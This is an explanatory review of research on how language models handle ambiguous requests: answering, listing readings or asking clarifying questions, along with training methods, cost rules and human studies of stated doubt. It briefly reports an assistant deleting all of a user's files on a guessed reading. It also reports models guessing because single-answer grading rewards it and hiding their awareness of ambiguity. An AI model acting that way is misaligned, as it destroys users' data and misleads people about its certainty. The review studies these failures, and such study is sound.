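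With all the details supplied, the agents solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the details, they solved 5% to 39%. The drop overstates how poor their judgement was, because a task was solvable only if the agent resolved every gap. An agent that resolves each gap 61% of the time will resolve all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time.

Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could look at the databases, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking at them. A test that shows a model only the initial request can therefore greatly underestimate its ability to notice missing information.

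Newer models can ask useful questions when told to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs and told agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, asking questions made up for more than half of the loss from missing information. But GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, still completed only 67% of the tasks after questioning the client.

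These results can't show how often the models would have asked without the instruction. It is also unclear whether newer models are more willing to ask than the ones Su and Cardie tested. GPT-5.2 asked far more often than any of those, but it had a tool for asking, and its tasks were missing important details. The older models were given short trivia questions and told to answer.

### Why models answer instead of asking

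One proposed cause is grading against a single reference answer. Min and colleagues point out that earlier work on such questions assumed that each had one correct answer. If the answer key for the snake question contains only "Sterling Holloway", a model that names Holloway gets full marks and a model that asks which film the user means gets none. Guessing scores better than asking even when a question has twenty equally likely readings, because a guess still matches the key 5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues make the same criticism of programming tests, where an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores as well as one that asked.

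This kind of grading clearly favours guessing, but that doesn't prove it made current models guess. The best evidence that rewards matter comes from Trinh and colleagues, who rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about real gaps and avoiding needless questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and programming. Rewards can therefore change how a model asks questions, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of grading against one answer.

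A second proposed cause is that the people who rate replies during training prefer complete ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters choose a full answer based on a guess over a clarifying question, which is an incomplete reply. Su and Cardie similarly suggest that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity because showing it earns no reward. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tested how raters choose between an answer and a clarifying question.

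The third explanation is that raters usually see only the next reply, so they can't tell whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer later. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested part of this idea with three small models that always asked a clarifying question. They trained one version of each model with an existing reward model, which had learned from comparisons of single replies. They trained another version by simulating the user's response to each question and rewarding questions that led to the answer the user wanted.

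Looking one turn ahead raised the F1 score of the final answers by 5 to 7 points, while the reward model based on single replies changed it by −1 to +2 points. This is good evidence that single replies are a poor basis for choosing between clarifying questions. It doesn't show that judging single replies discourages models from asking, because the models in this comparison could not answer directly.

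In a further experiment, the models could either answer or ask a clarifying question. Training that took the next turn into account raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 asked for clarification from 12% to 56%, with smaller increases for the other two models. The experiment included no matching models trained on single replies, so it can't show how much of the low asking rate comes from that kind of training.

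All three explanations assume that the model has noticed the ambiguity, but often it may not have. Several of Su and Cardie's models could hardly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Trinh and colleagues found that some of their agents held a wrong belief and never noticed a gap, while others recognised that they were uncertain and still made the error. Rewarding agents for asking questions may not be enough for those that miss the gap, because they also need to learn what to look for.

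*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that simple changes to the prompt made some models more efficient and others better at working out what the user meant. The low rates in these studies therefore partly reflect a default that users and developers can change. The paper also found that models with high accuracy did not always have a good policy for when to ask questions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

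OpenAI publishes guidelines for model behaviour called the Model Spec. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists one of the defaults in the February 2025 version as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Under this version, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. The consequences of a wrong guess therefore matter, because a user who gets the voice actor from the wrong film can ask again, while deleted files may be impossible to recover.

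OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. It also reports that models should be truthful about their uncertainty, which supports stating an assumption when the context doesn't make clear what the person wants.

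Context makes some clarifying questions unnecessary. If a user who has just been discussing the 2016 remake of *The Jungle Book* asks who voiced Kaa, the model can answer "Scarlett Johansson" and mention the film. A memory from an earlier conversation is less reliable, because someone who asked about the remake last month may have watched the 1967 film today.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the update, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

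Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and plays a large part in their training. Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles and good judgement to specific rules, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Under this approach, whether to answer, state an assumption or ask is mostly a matter of judgement.

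The practical difference from OpenAI's 2025 default may be small, because "when appropriate" also leaves the decision to the model. Such wording is hard to test, since an evaluator can't tell from it whether GPT-5.4 should have asked for clarification on 15% of the vaguest research questions or on nearly all of them.

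## When to answer, list the readings or ask back

An instruction to ask "when appropriate" is easier to apply once each kind of reply has a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for answering the wrong reading, 1 for asking a clarifying question, and 0.25 for each reading in a list, because the user has to read it. The best reply has the lowest expected penalty, which is the average over all readings, weighted by their probabilities.

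### The expected cost of each reply

If the likeliest reading has probability p, the expected costs are:

- one answer: 10 × (1 − p)
- a list of k readings: 0.25 × k + 10 × the total probability of the readings left out
- a clarifying question: 1

If two readings have probabilities of 97% and 3%, giving one answer has an expected loss of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for listing both and 1 for asking, so the system should answer. At 80% and 20%, the expected loss of one answer rises to 2, so the system should list both. With ten readings, the most likely at 30%, the expected loss is 7 for one answer and 2.5 for a full list. Every shorter list also has an expected loss above 1, so the system should ask.

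The loss from each kind of reply depends on the stakes and the user. The table shows the reply with the lowest expected loss in each case, along with that loss. In the last column, the other nine readings are equally likely.

| Change in prices | 97% and 3% | 80% and 20% | Ten readings, likeliest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Answer (0.3) | List (0.5) | Ask (1) |
| A wrong reading costs 1 | Answer (0.03) | Answer (0.2) | Answer (0.7) |
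| A wrong reading costs 100 | List (0.5) | List (0.5) | Ask (1) |
| A question costs 3 | Answer (0.3) | List (0.5) | List (2.5) |
| A question costs 0.2 | Ask (0.2) | Ask (0.2) | Ask (0.2) |
| Each listed reading costs 1 | Answer (0.3) | Ask (1) | Ask (1) |

When mistakes hardly matter, guessing is best even if the question has ten readings. When mistakes are very serious, even a reading with a probability of 3% is worth mentioning. An impatient user is better off with a long list of readings than with a clarifying question. The last row might describe a voice assistant, whose user can't skim.

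The rule so far assumes that the user's reply settles the reading and that the model can then answer correctly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the reply − value of the best action now − cost of the question

The system asks the question with the highest net value, and acts if no question has a positive net value. When two readings have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a question that settles the reading reduces the expected loss by 2 and carries a penalty of 1, so its net value is 1. Asking is less useful when the model may still answer the clarified question incorrectly. With GPT-4.1's accuracy of 55% on clarified AmbigQA questions, asking raises the chance of a correct answer only from 44% to 55%. That reduces the expected loss by 1.1, so the net value falls to 0.1.

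People follow this logic in part. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to choose a reply to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When customers were equally likely to want either of two kinds of drink, participants tended to list everything on a short menu and to ask more often when the menu was long. In a second experiment, people imagined a friend telling them to get a pot from the cabinet. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating by only about 4 points. In these imagined scenes, people responded more to whether there was any doubt than to how bad a mistake would be.

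### Answers that cover several readings

A good list gives the condition for each answer, as in "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film, Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 remake". With only the names, the user would have to find out who was in which film. Putting the likeliest reading first saves time. If two readings have probabilities of 80% and 20%, users read 1.2 entries on average to find the right one, compared with 1.8 in the reverse order. Readings with the same answer can share an entry.

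When one reading is much more likely than the rest, answering with the assumption stated may be enough. "In the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway" adds a few words, but a user who meant the remake can see the mismatch and ask again. If this reduces the loss caused by a wrong reading from 10 to 2, and the assumed reading is 97% likely, the expected loss falls from 0.3 to 0.06.

AmbigQA requires an answer for every reading. ASQA (Stelmakh et al., 2022) extends it with long-form answers and supporting context, as Su and Cardie describe. ASQA checks whether a long answer covers a reading by having a reading-comprehension model try to answer the clarified question from that answer alone. The best systems at the time scored well below people.

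Later results suggest that telling a model to list several answers doesn't make the list good. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, made the small model Gemma 2 9B use the same kind of reply for every question. A simulated user then picked out the answer for the intended reading. The table shows how closely that answer matched the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. PACIFIC is a set of questions about financial documents, which the model could read.

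| Reply | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14 | 36 | 52 | 72 |
| Several answers | 16 | 34 | 55 | 63 |
| A question, then one answer | 16 | 32 | 63 | 69 |

Listing the readings helped slightly on ambiguous questions but hurt on clear ones, especially in PACIFIC. Asking back helped much more in PACIFIC than in AmbigQA, probably because PACIFIC's documents contained the facts and the main difficulty was identifying which one the user wanted. In AmbigQA, the model often couldn't answer the question under any reading.

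### Predicting when a question will help

To apply the expected-cost rule, a system needs the probabilities of the readings. Intent-Sim, a method from Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimates them by simulating the user:

1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It produces ten replies that a user might give.
3. A second model groups replies with the same meaning.
4. The entropy of the groups' shares measures how ambiguous the request is.

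For the request "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The user meant awards won in 80% of the simulated replies, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Unlike semantic entropy, which measures the spread of the model's answers, this entropy measures the spread of the user's possible intentions, so gaps in the model's factual knowledge should affect it less.

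Zhang and Choi tested whether Intent-Sim picks the right requests to ask about. If a system can ask about only 10% of requests, choosing them at random should give about 10% of the improvement from asking about every request. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, Intent-Sim gave 17% of that improvement at a 10% budget and 49% at a 30% budget. Semantic entropy did equally well. With a small Llama 2 model, Intent-Sim gave only 6% and 26%, worse than random choice.

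Zhang and Choi also measured how often each method ranked a request that would benefit from a clarifying question higher than one that would not. Intent-Sim was the best of four methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but its highest score was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. They supplied the clarifying exchanges used in the test, which were written with knowledge of the possible readings. The results therefore show how well the method chooses when to ask, but not how useful its own questions would be.

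A later test with a much stronger model found little benefit from Intent-Sim. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, had GPT-5.4 talk to a simulated user and counted the conversations in which it made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. On AmbigQA, 30% of conversations met this standard with Intent-Sim, compared with 32% when GPT-5.4 had no instructions about ambiguity. On both database and chart requests, the two results were within a percentage point.

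Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to a medical diagnosis worth 10 points and to an answer in a guessing game worth 1. Asking a question that settles the answer raises the expected score by 2 points for the diagnosis and 0.2 for the game. If asking loses 0.5 points, it is worthwhile only for the diagnosis, but a rule based on confidence alone treats the two cases alike.

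Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate how valuable it would be to ask the user a question. The model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals, then estimates how each possible reply would change them. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Across different penalties for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. Its main weakness is that it relies on the model's own probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated.

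### Training on how the conversation ends

A developer can also train a model to choose its reply without an explicit calculation. Zhang, Knox and Choi, whose look-ahead training improved the clarifying questions of three small models, had each model write six such questions and one direct answer for every request. They scored each question by the share of simulated users, one for each known reading of the request, who ended up with the right answer. They then trained the models to favor higher-scoring replies, with ties going to the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

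The trained models learned what to ask better than when to ask. When a Llama 2 model could choose between answering and asking, its choices agreed with AmbigQA's ambiguity labels 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices. Some disagreement with the labels is reasonable, because asking is pointless if the model can't answer any reading. But the model's final answers also scored only slightly higher, at 24.3 out of 100, compared with 23.4 when it asked just as often but at random.

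*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents ACT, a method that gives the model more direct feedback on whether to answer or ask. It starts from conversations labeled with the right choice. The model learns from pairs of replies, one good and one bad, that differ in this choice. During training, it also writes its own reply. If it makes the wrong choice, that reply becomes the bad example. If it makes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the final answer determines whether the reply counts as good or bad.

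Chen and colleagues compared ACT with ordinary training on the same example conversations, using a model with seven billion parameters. On PACIFIC, they scored the model's decisions to answer or ask with an F1 score that weights both equally. For database requests, they counted how often the final query returned the right result.

| Training conversations | PACIFIC decisions, ordinary | PACIFIC decisions, ACT | Correct database queries, ordinary | Correct database queries, ACT |
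|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69 | 82 | 22% | 44% |
| 250 | 87 | 90 | 51% | 52% |

ACT helps most when examples are scarce. Ordinary training on all 14,000 database conversations produced 63% correct queries, more than ACT produced with 250 conversations. In a third test, on questions about short texts, ACT improved the answers but not always the decisions about whether to answer or ask. When ACT did not simulate the rest of the conversation, its score on PACIFIC for answers after a clarifying question fell from 57 to 50.

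The method depends on the labels, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators think a request needs a clarifying question, the model learns to ask one, however much it would inconvenience a particular user.

Berant and colleagues put these costs in the prompt and trained a model to respond to them. The reward for a conversation is

reward = accuracy − α × number of clarifying questions − β × number of words in the final reply

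Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so if α is 2, a question is worth asking when it raises expected accuracy by more than 2 points. If β is 0.7, a list that adds ten words is worth giving when it raises expected accuracy by more than 7 points. For each request and pair of values for α and β, the researchers generated many conversations and found the sequence of moves with the highest reward, averaged over all readings so that a lucky guess wouldn't pass for a good policy. They then trained the model on the best examples of that sequence.

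Without such training, even stronger models used the prices poorly. The table shows how often each model asked a clarifying question on AmbigQA.

| Model | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, but it listed several answers so often that its average reward on ambiguous questions was −20. The trained model had less factual knowledge but earned 7, while an untrained copy that always gave one answer earned 1.

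The trained model was less reliable on individual requests. When a change in the per-word penalty should have changed whether it gave a list, it made the right change in only 9% of cases on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. Berant and colleagues also treated all readings of a question as equally likely, so their results don't show whether the model can distinguish a reading that is 97% likely from one that is 50% likely, a distinction central to the expected-cost rule.

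Newer work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many conversations and learns from their rewards. *CIGAsk*, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), has one reward for the decision to ask and another for the information a question brings. Without the reward for the decision to ask, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests, and the share of failed questions roughly doubled. Some of these failed because the model answered its own question before the user could reply. When only the information reward was removed, the model still chose well when to ask, but its answers after the user's reply were worse.

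In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied requests for images, which have a practically unlimited number of possible readings. They removed up to 15 details from a full description of a photograph and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to recover them by asking a simulated user, rewarding it for the share it recovered. With one question per missing detail, the model recovered 28% before training and 78% after. Without questions, the untrained and trained models recovered 15% and 14%, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. But when the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered less.

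### What questions cost the user

Telling a model to ask whenever a request is ambiguous can lead to tedious conversations. Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this instruction in one condition and, in another, a prompt they had refined by reviewing earlier conversations for mistakes. The table shows averages per conversation on AmbigQA. The count of irrelevant questions gives less weight to those asked early, when the model has little information about what the user wants.

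| Instruction | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Ask if ambiguous | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Refined prompt | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

Some of the repetition came from the model splitting a settled point into ever finer ones. It also asked users to confirm things it had already inferred correctly. The accuracy of its final answers was 60%, compared with 63% without the instruction.

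The last column gives a needless question the same weight as a wrong assumption. With the penalties used earlier, constant asking would still be the better policy. Its wrong assumptions would add 2.8, and even if all 4.2 turns were questions, the total would be 7.0, compared with 8.1 from wrong assumptions alone without the instruction. But in this test, the simulated user could correct a wrong assumption in the next reply, so a penalty of 10 is probably too high. The refined prompt also came from conversations on the same three data sets, so it may help less elsewhere. The study did not test lists as an alternative, because it counted each listed answer as a separate assumption.

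The number of questions is only part of the burden. In a study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people described a photograph to the trained and untrained models, answered questions for as long as they liked, and then received a generated image.

| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

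People answered fewer questions and spent less time with the trained model, and the images resembled the photographs more closely. But people also read and wrote more, because the trained model's questions were about 20 words longer. The study did not measure how tiring they found this. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone who wants an image for a birthday card may not have decided what should be in it.

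### When one question is not enough

If a request leaves out three details and the most likely value of each has a probability of 80%, a system that guesses will get all three right only about 51% of the time. Using the values above, guessing has an expected penalty of 4.9, compared with 3 for asking three separate questions. One question that covers all three details would have an even lower penalty if the user can answer it easily.

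Many training methods don't cover ambiguity that takes more than one question to resolve. Zhang, Knox and Choi allowed at most one clarifying question, as did Berant and colleagues. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on dialogues in which they had to work out what an ambiguous phrase referred to, which sometimes took two or three questions. The table shows how often each method asked exactly the right number of questions and then chose the correct referent.

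| Training method | Two questions needed | Three questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 66% | 25% |
| ArCHer (reinforcement learning) | 62% | 20% |
| The paper's own method | 85% | 56% |

Both standard reinforcement learning methods did worse than learning from examples. Average rewards can hide a model's failure to ask enough questions. In one training run, a model answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three, yet its average reward was 0.88. No method could have reached 100% on the three-question group, because even the ideal policy could not resolve some of those cases within the limit.

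### How simulated users distort the results

Most of these methods learn from simulated users, and most of the tests use them too. A simulated user always replies, has a precisely defined goal and may reveal more than a person could. In their test, Zhang, Knox and Choi had GPT-4 play the user and gave it the answer the user was supposed to want. They discarded replies that contained this answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. For example, a simulated user given the answer "Scarlett Johansson" could say that the voice belongs to a woman, while a real user may not know that.

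Asking helped even on questions with only one reference answer. With Llama 2, the score on these questions rose from 25 for direct answers to 38 for the trained model that always asked. Zhang, Knox and Choi take the increase as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But hints in the simulated user's replies may explain part of the increase, and if so, that part would disappear with real users.

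Dutta and colleagues measured how often simulated users reveal too much. They compared an ordinary simulated user with one that could reveal only a fixed set of preferences, and only when the model asked about them or got them wrong. With GPT-5 as the user, the ordinary version revealed too much in 3.1% of cases and the restricted one in 1.7%. The ordinary version also accepted answers that did not match its stated preferences in 5.3% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the restricted one. As a result, the ordinary version's conversations were shorter.

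The effect on accuracy was less clear. With GPT-5 as the user, the model under test reached 63% with the ordinary version and 62% with the restricted one, a difference well within the variation between runs. With the weaker Phi-4 as the user, it reached 45% and 62%, because the ordinary version often invented things. A poor simulation can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

The study by Pranav M R and colleagues measured similarity to the target in the same way for simulated and real users, so the two can be roughly compared. The trained model's advantage over the untrained one ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 with simulated users, depending on the type of comparison and the test conditions, and from 0.01 to 0.03 with people. Part of the gap is due to the requests themselves, since people wrote their own, often long ones, while the simulated requests had details deliberately removed.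 The improvement carried over to people, but it was much smaller than the simulation alone would have suggested.

Training with simulated impatient users did not help either. The model trained with users who might stop replying at any time recovered 66% of the missing details from such users, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69%. Unlike the simulated users, real people stopped sooner with the better model, perhaps because they felt they had already told it what mattered.

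### Agents whose mistakes are hard to undo

A chatbot can give two answers, but an agent usually can't act on two readings at once. It can't both delete a file and keep it, for example, so it has to choose between acting and asking. With the original penalties, asking is better when the chance of a wrong reading exceeds 10%. If the penalty for a mistake is 1,000, as it might be for losing irreplaceable files, asking is better above 0.1%.

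A mistake does less harm if the user can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that accounts for this by comparing the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. If correcting a badly formatted table carries a penalty of 2, acting on a guess that is 80% likely to be right has an expected penalty of 0.4, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. The paper reports that this agent was more successful and asked fewer questions than several alternatives, including a method that picks the question that removes the most uncertainty. That method can waste questions on details that would not change what the agent does.

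Mistakes also take more work to fix as the agent builds on them. If a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and asking takes as much effort as redoing one step, asking is worthwhile once more than five steps depend on the answer. It is best to ask before starting those steps. An agent can sometimes make its guess easier to undo, for instance by moving files to a separate folder instead of deleting them, or by reserving a ticket before paying for it.

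An agent might ask about a detail later anyway, so the value of asking now is how much better the agent does than if it had continued on its own. *CLEAT* (2026) trains a separate controller to estimate this difference. During training, *CLEAT* compares attempts at the same task in which the agent first asks about a particular detail, such as a travel date or budget, with attempts in which it continues on its own. The results train both the controller and the agent, because a good question helps only if the agent uses the reply well, and an agent that misapplies the reply can do worse than if it had never asked.

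## How people act on one answer, several answers and stated doubt

A list of answers, a caveat or a clarifying question helps only if the reader uses it well. In most experiments, people read a language model's answers to a question and then answered it themselves. Nearly all the questions had one correct answer, so any doubt or disagreement came from the model's errors and not from ambiguity. The results are therefore limited evidence about ambiguous questions, such as the name of the snake in The Jungle Book, where two answers can both be correct.

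### Why a fluent answer seems more certain than it is

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but the user normally sees only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures two resulting gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the probability the model assigns to it. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

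The study's 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a GPT-4o model answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, both gaps narrowed.

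Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge by the text. People who ask a chatbot something they don't know are in the same position. A detailed paragraph about Scarlett Johansson's performance would probably satisfy a user who has never heard of the 1967 film.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The simplest remedy is to state the doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone could also search the internet.

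The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly. The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the average of the last two columns does not exactly match the first.

| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without doubt | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 68% | 89% | 40% |

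First-person doubt raised overall accuracy by 9 points. The impersonal form raised it by 4, which was not significant. Both gains came from questions that the AI got wrong, but even with first-person doubt, participants missed about half of them. The group without AI did best overall, partly because the AI was wrong so often. People in that group searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people whose AI expressed no doubt.

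The researchers added doubt to the AI's answers at random, so it appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. In the impersonal group, when the AI's answer was right, participants' accuracy was 95% without stated doubt and 83% with it. When the AI's answer was wrong, their accuracy was 33% without doubt and 48% with it. Stating doubt would therefore help more if a system could do it mainly on its wrong answers.

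First-person doubt also seems to have made people warier of answers that expressed none. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% in the group whose AI never expressed doubt. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, averaging 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3. The comparison of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, so these patterns need confirmation.

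The two phrases also suggest different reasons for the doubt. "I'm not sure" suggests ignorance, while "It's not clear" suggests a problem with the question or the evidence. Some participants read them this way. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. If a model can list both casts of The Jungle Book and the only uncertainty is which film the user means, "It depends on the film" would be more accurate than either phrase.

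Calibrated doubt can still be little help. If a model gets 75% of questions right and says "75% sure" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. If it gave the doubtful answers with a warning instead, about six in ten warnings would be on correct answers. Participants in these experiments saw only a few answers in one session, so the results don't show whether people would keep heeding such warnings.

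### Removing doubtful details or making them vague

A system can also leave out the details it doubts. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 fellow IBM employees short biographies that ChatGPT had written. On average, 43% of the claims in the biographies were false. One group read the original text, a second read it with the false parts highlighted, and a third read it with the true parts highlighted. The researchers removed the false parts for a fourth group and made them vague for a fifth. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

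Removing the false parts or making them vague raised the average trust rating from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5. Participants also judged whether a statement about each person was correct and could check it on Wikipedia.

| Version of the biography | Trust, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.2 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.3 | 78% |
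| False parts removed | 3.9 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.9 | 90% |

The last two groups judged statements significantly better than the group with highlighted errors, but not significantly better than the group with the original text. Surprisingly, highlighting the errors did not help. People who saw the highlighting opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of the biographies, compared with 58% in the original-text group. This difference was not significant, but some of these people may have relied on the highlighting instead of checking.

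The increase in trust was justified because human annotators had identified the false facts, so the edited biographies were more accurate. A deployed system has to estimate which facts are false, and its text might look just as careful if it removed true details and kept false ones.

Do and Geyer use "ambiguity" for the version with vague wording, though the request for a biography was clear. A vague answer would not help much with an ambiguous question. For example, "An American actor voiced the snake" is true of both Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson, but it doesn't name either actor or mention that there are two films.

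### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbot answers come with an explanation, and many also have links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

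| Added to the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. If people behaved the same way at every level of accuracy, sources alone would give the best results for an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, explanations and sources together would be better.

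The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources cited by chatbots, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

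Explanations also made people less curious. After a right answer without an explanation or sources, 71% of participants wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% after one with an explanation. This could matter for ambiguous questions, because users often discover by asking a follow-up question that the model has answered the wrong reading.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. One inconsistent explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader who compared the numbers could see that the share is about half, so this contradiction provided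 evidence for the right answer as well as a warning. The researchers did not create the contradictions or assign them at random, so the three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

### Two or three passages that disagree

Contradictions can also appear between answers. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After making a first guess, participants read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

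People rated the AI as less capable when the passages disagreed. The effect on comprehension is less clear, because average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or not. The researchers found that disagreement improved comprehension only when they adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages and whether the first one was correct. When they analyzed people who read two passages and people who read three separately, the improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation for the first group and not significant for the second.

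Even the result for two passages is hard to interpret. Two passages that disagree always pair a right answer with a wrong one, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of that pairing. The experiment also used only one question.

When participants saw a single passage, or several passages that all agreed, 54 of the 57 whose first guess differed from the AI's answer switched to it. Of the 19 people in this group whose first guess had been right, 18 switched to the wrong answer. When three passages disagreed, 38 of the 54 people whose first guess differed from the majority answer switched to it. Disagreement therefore made people more independent, but most still chose the majority answer.

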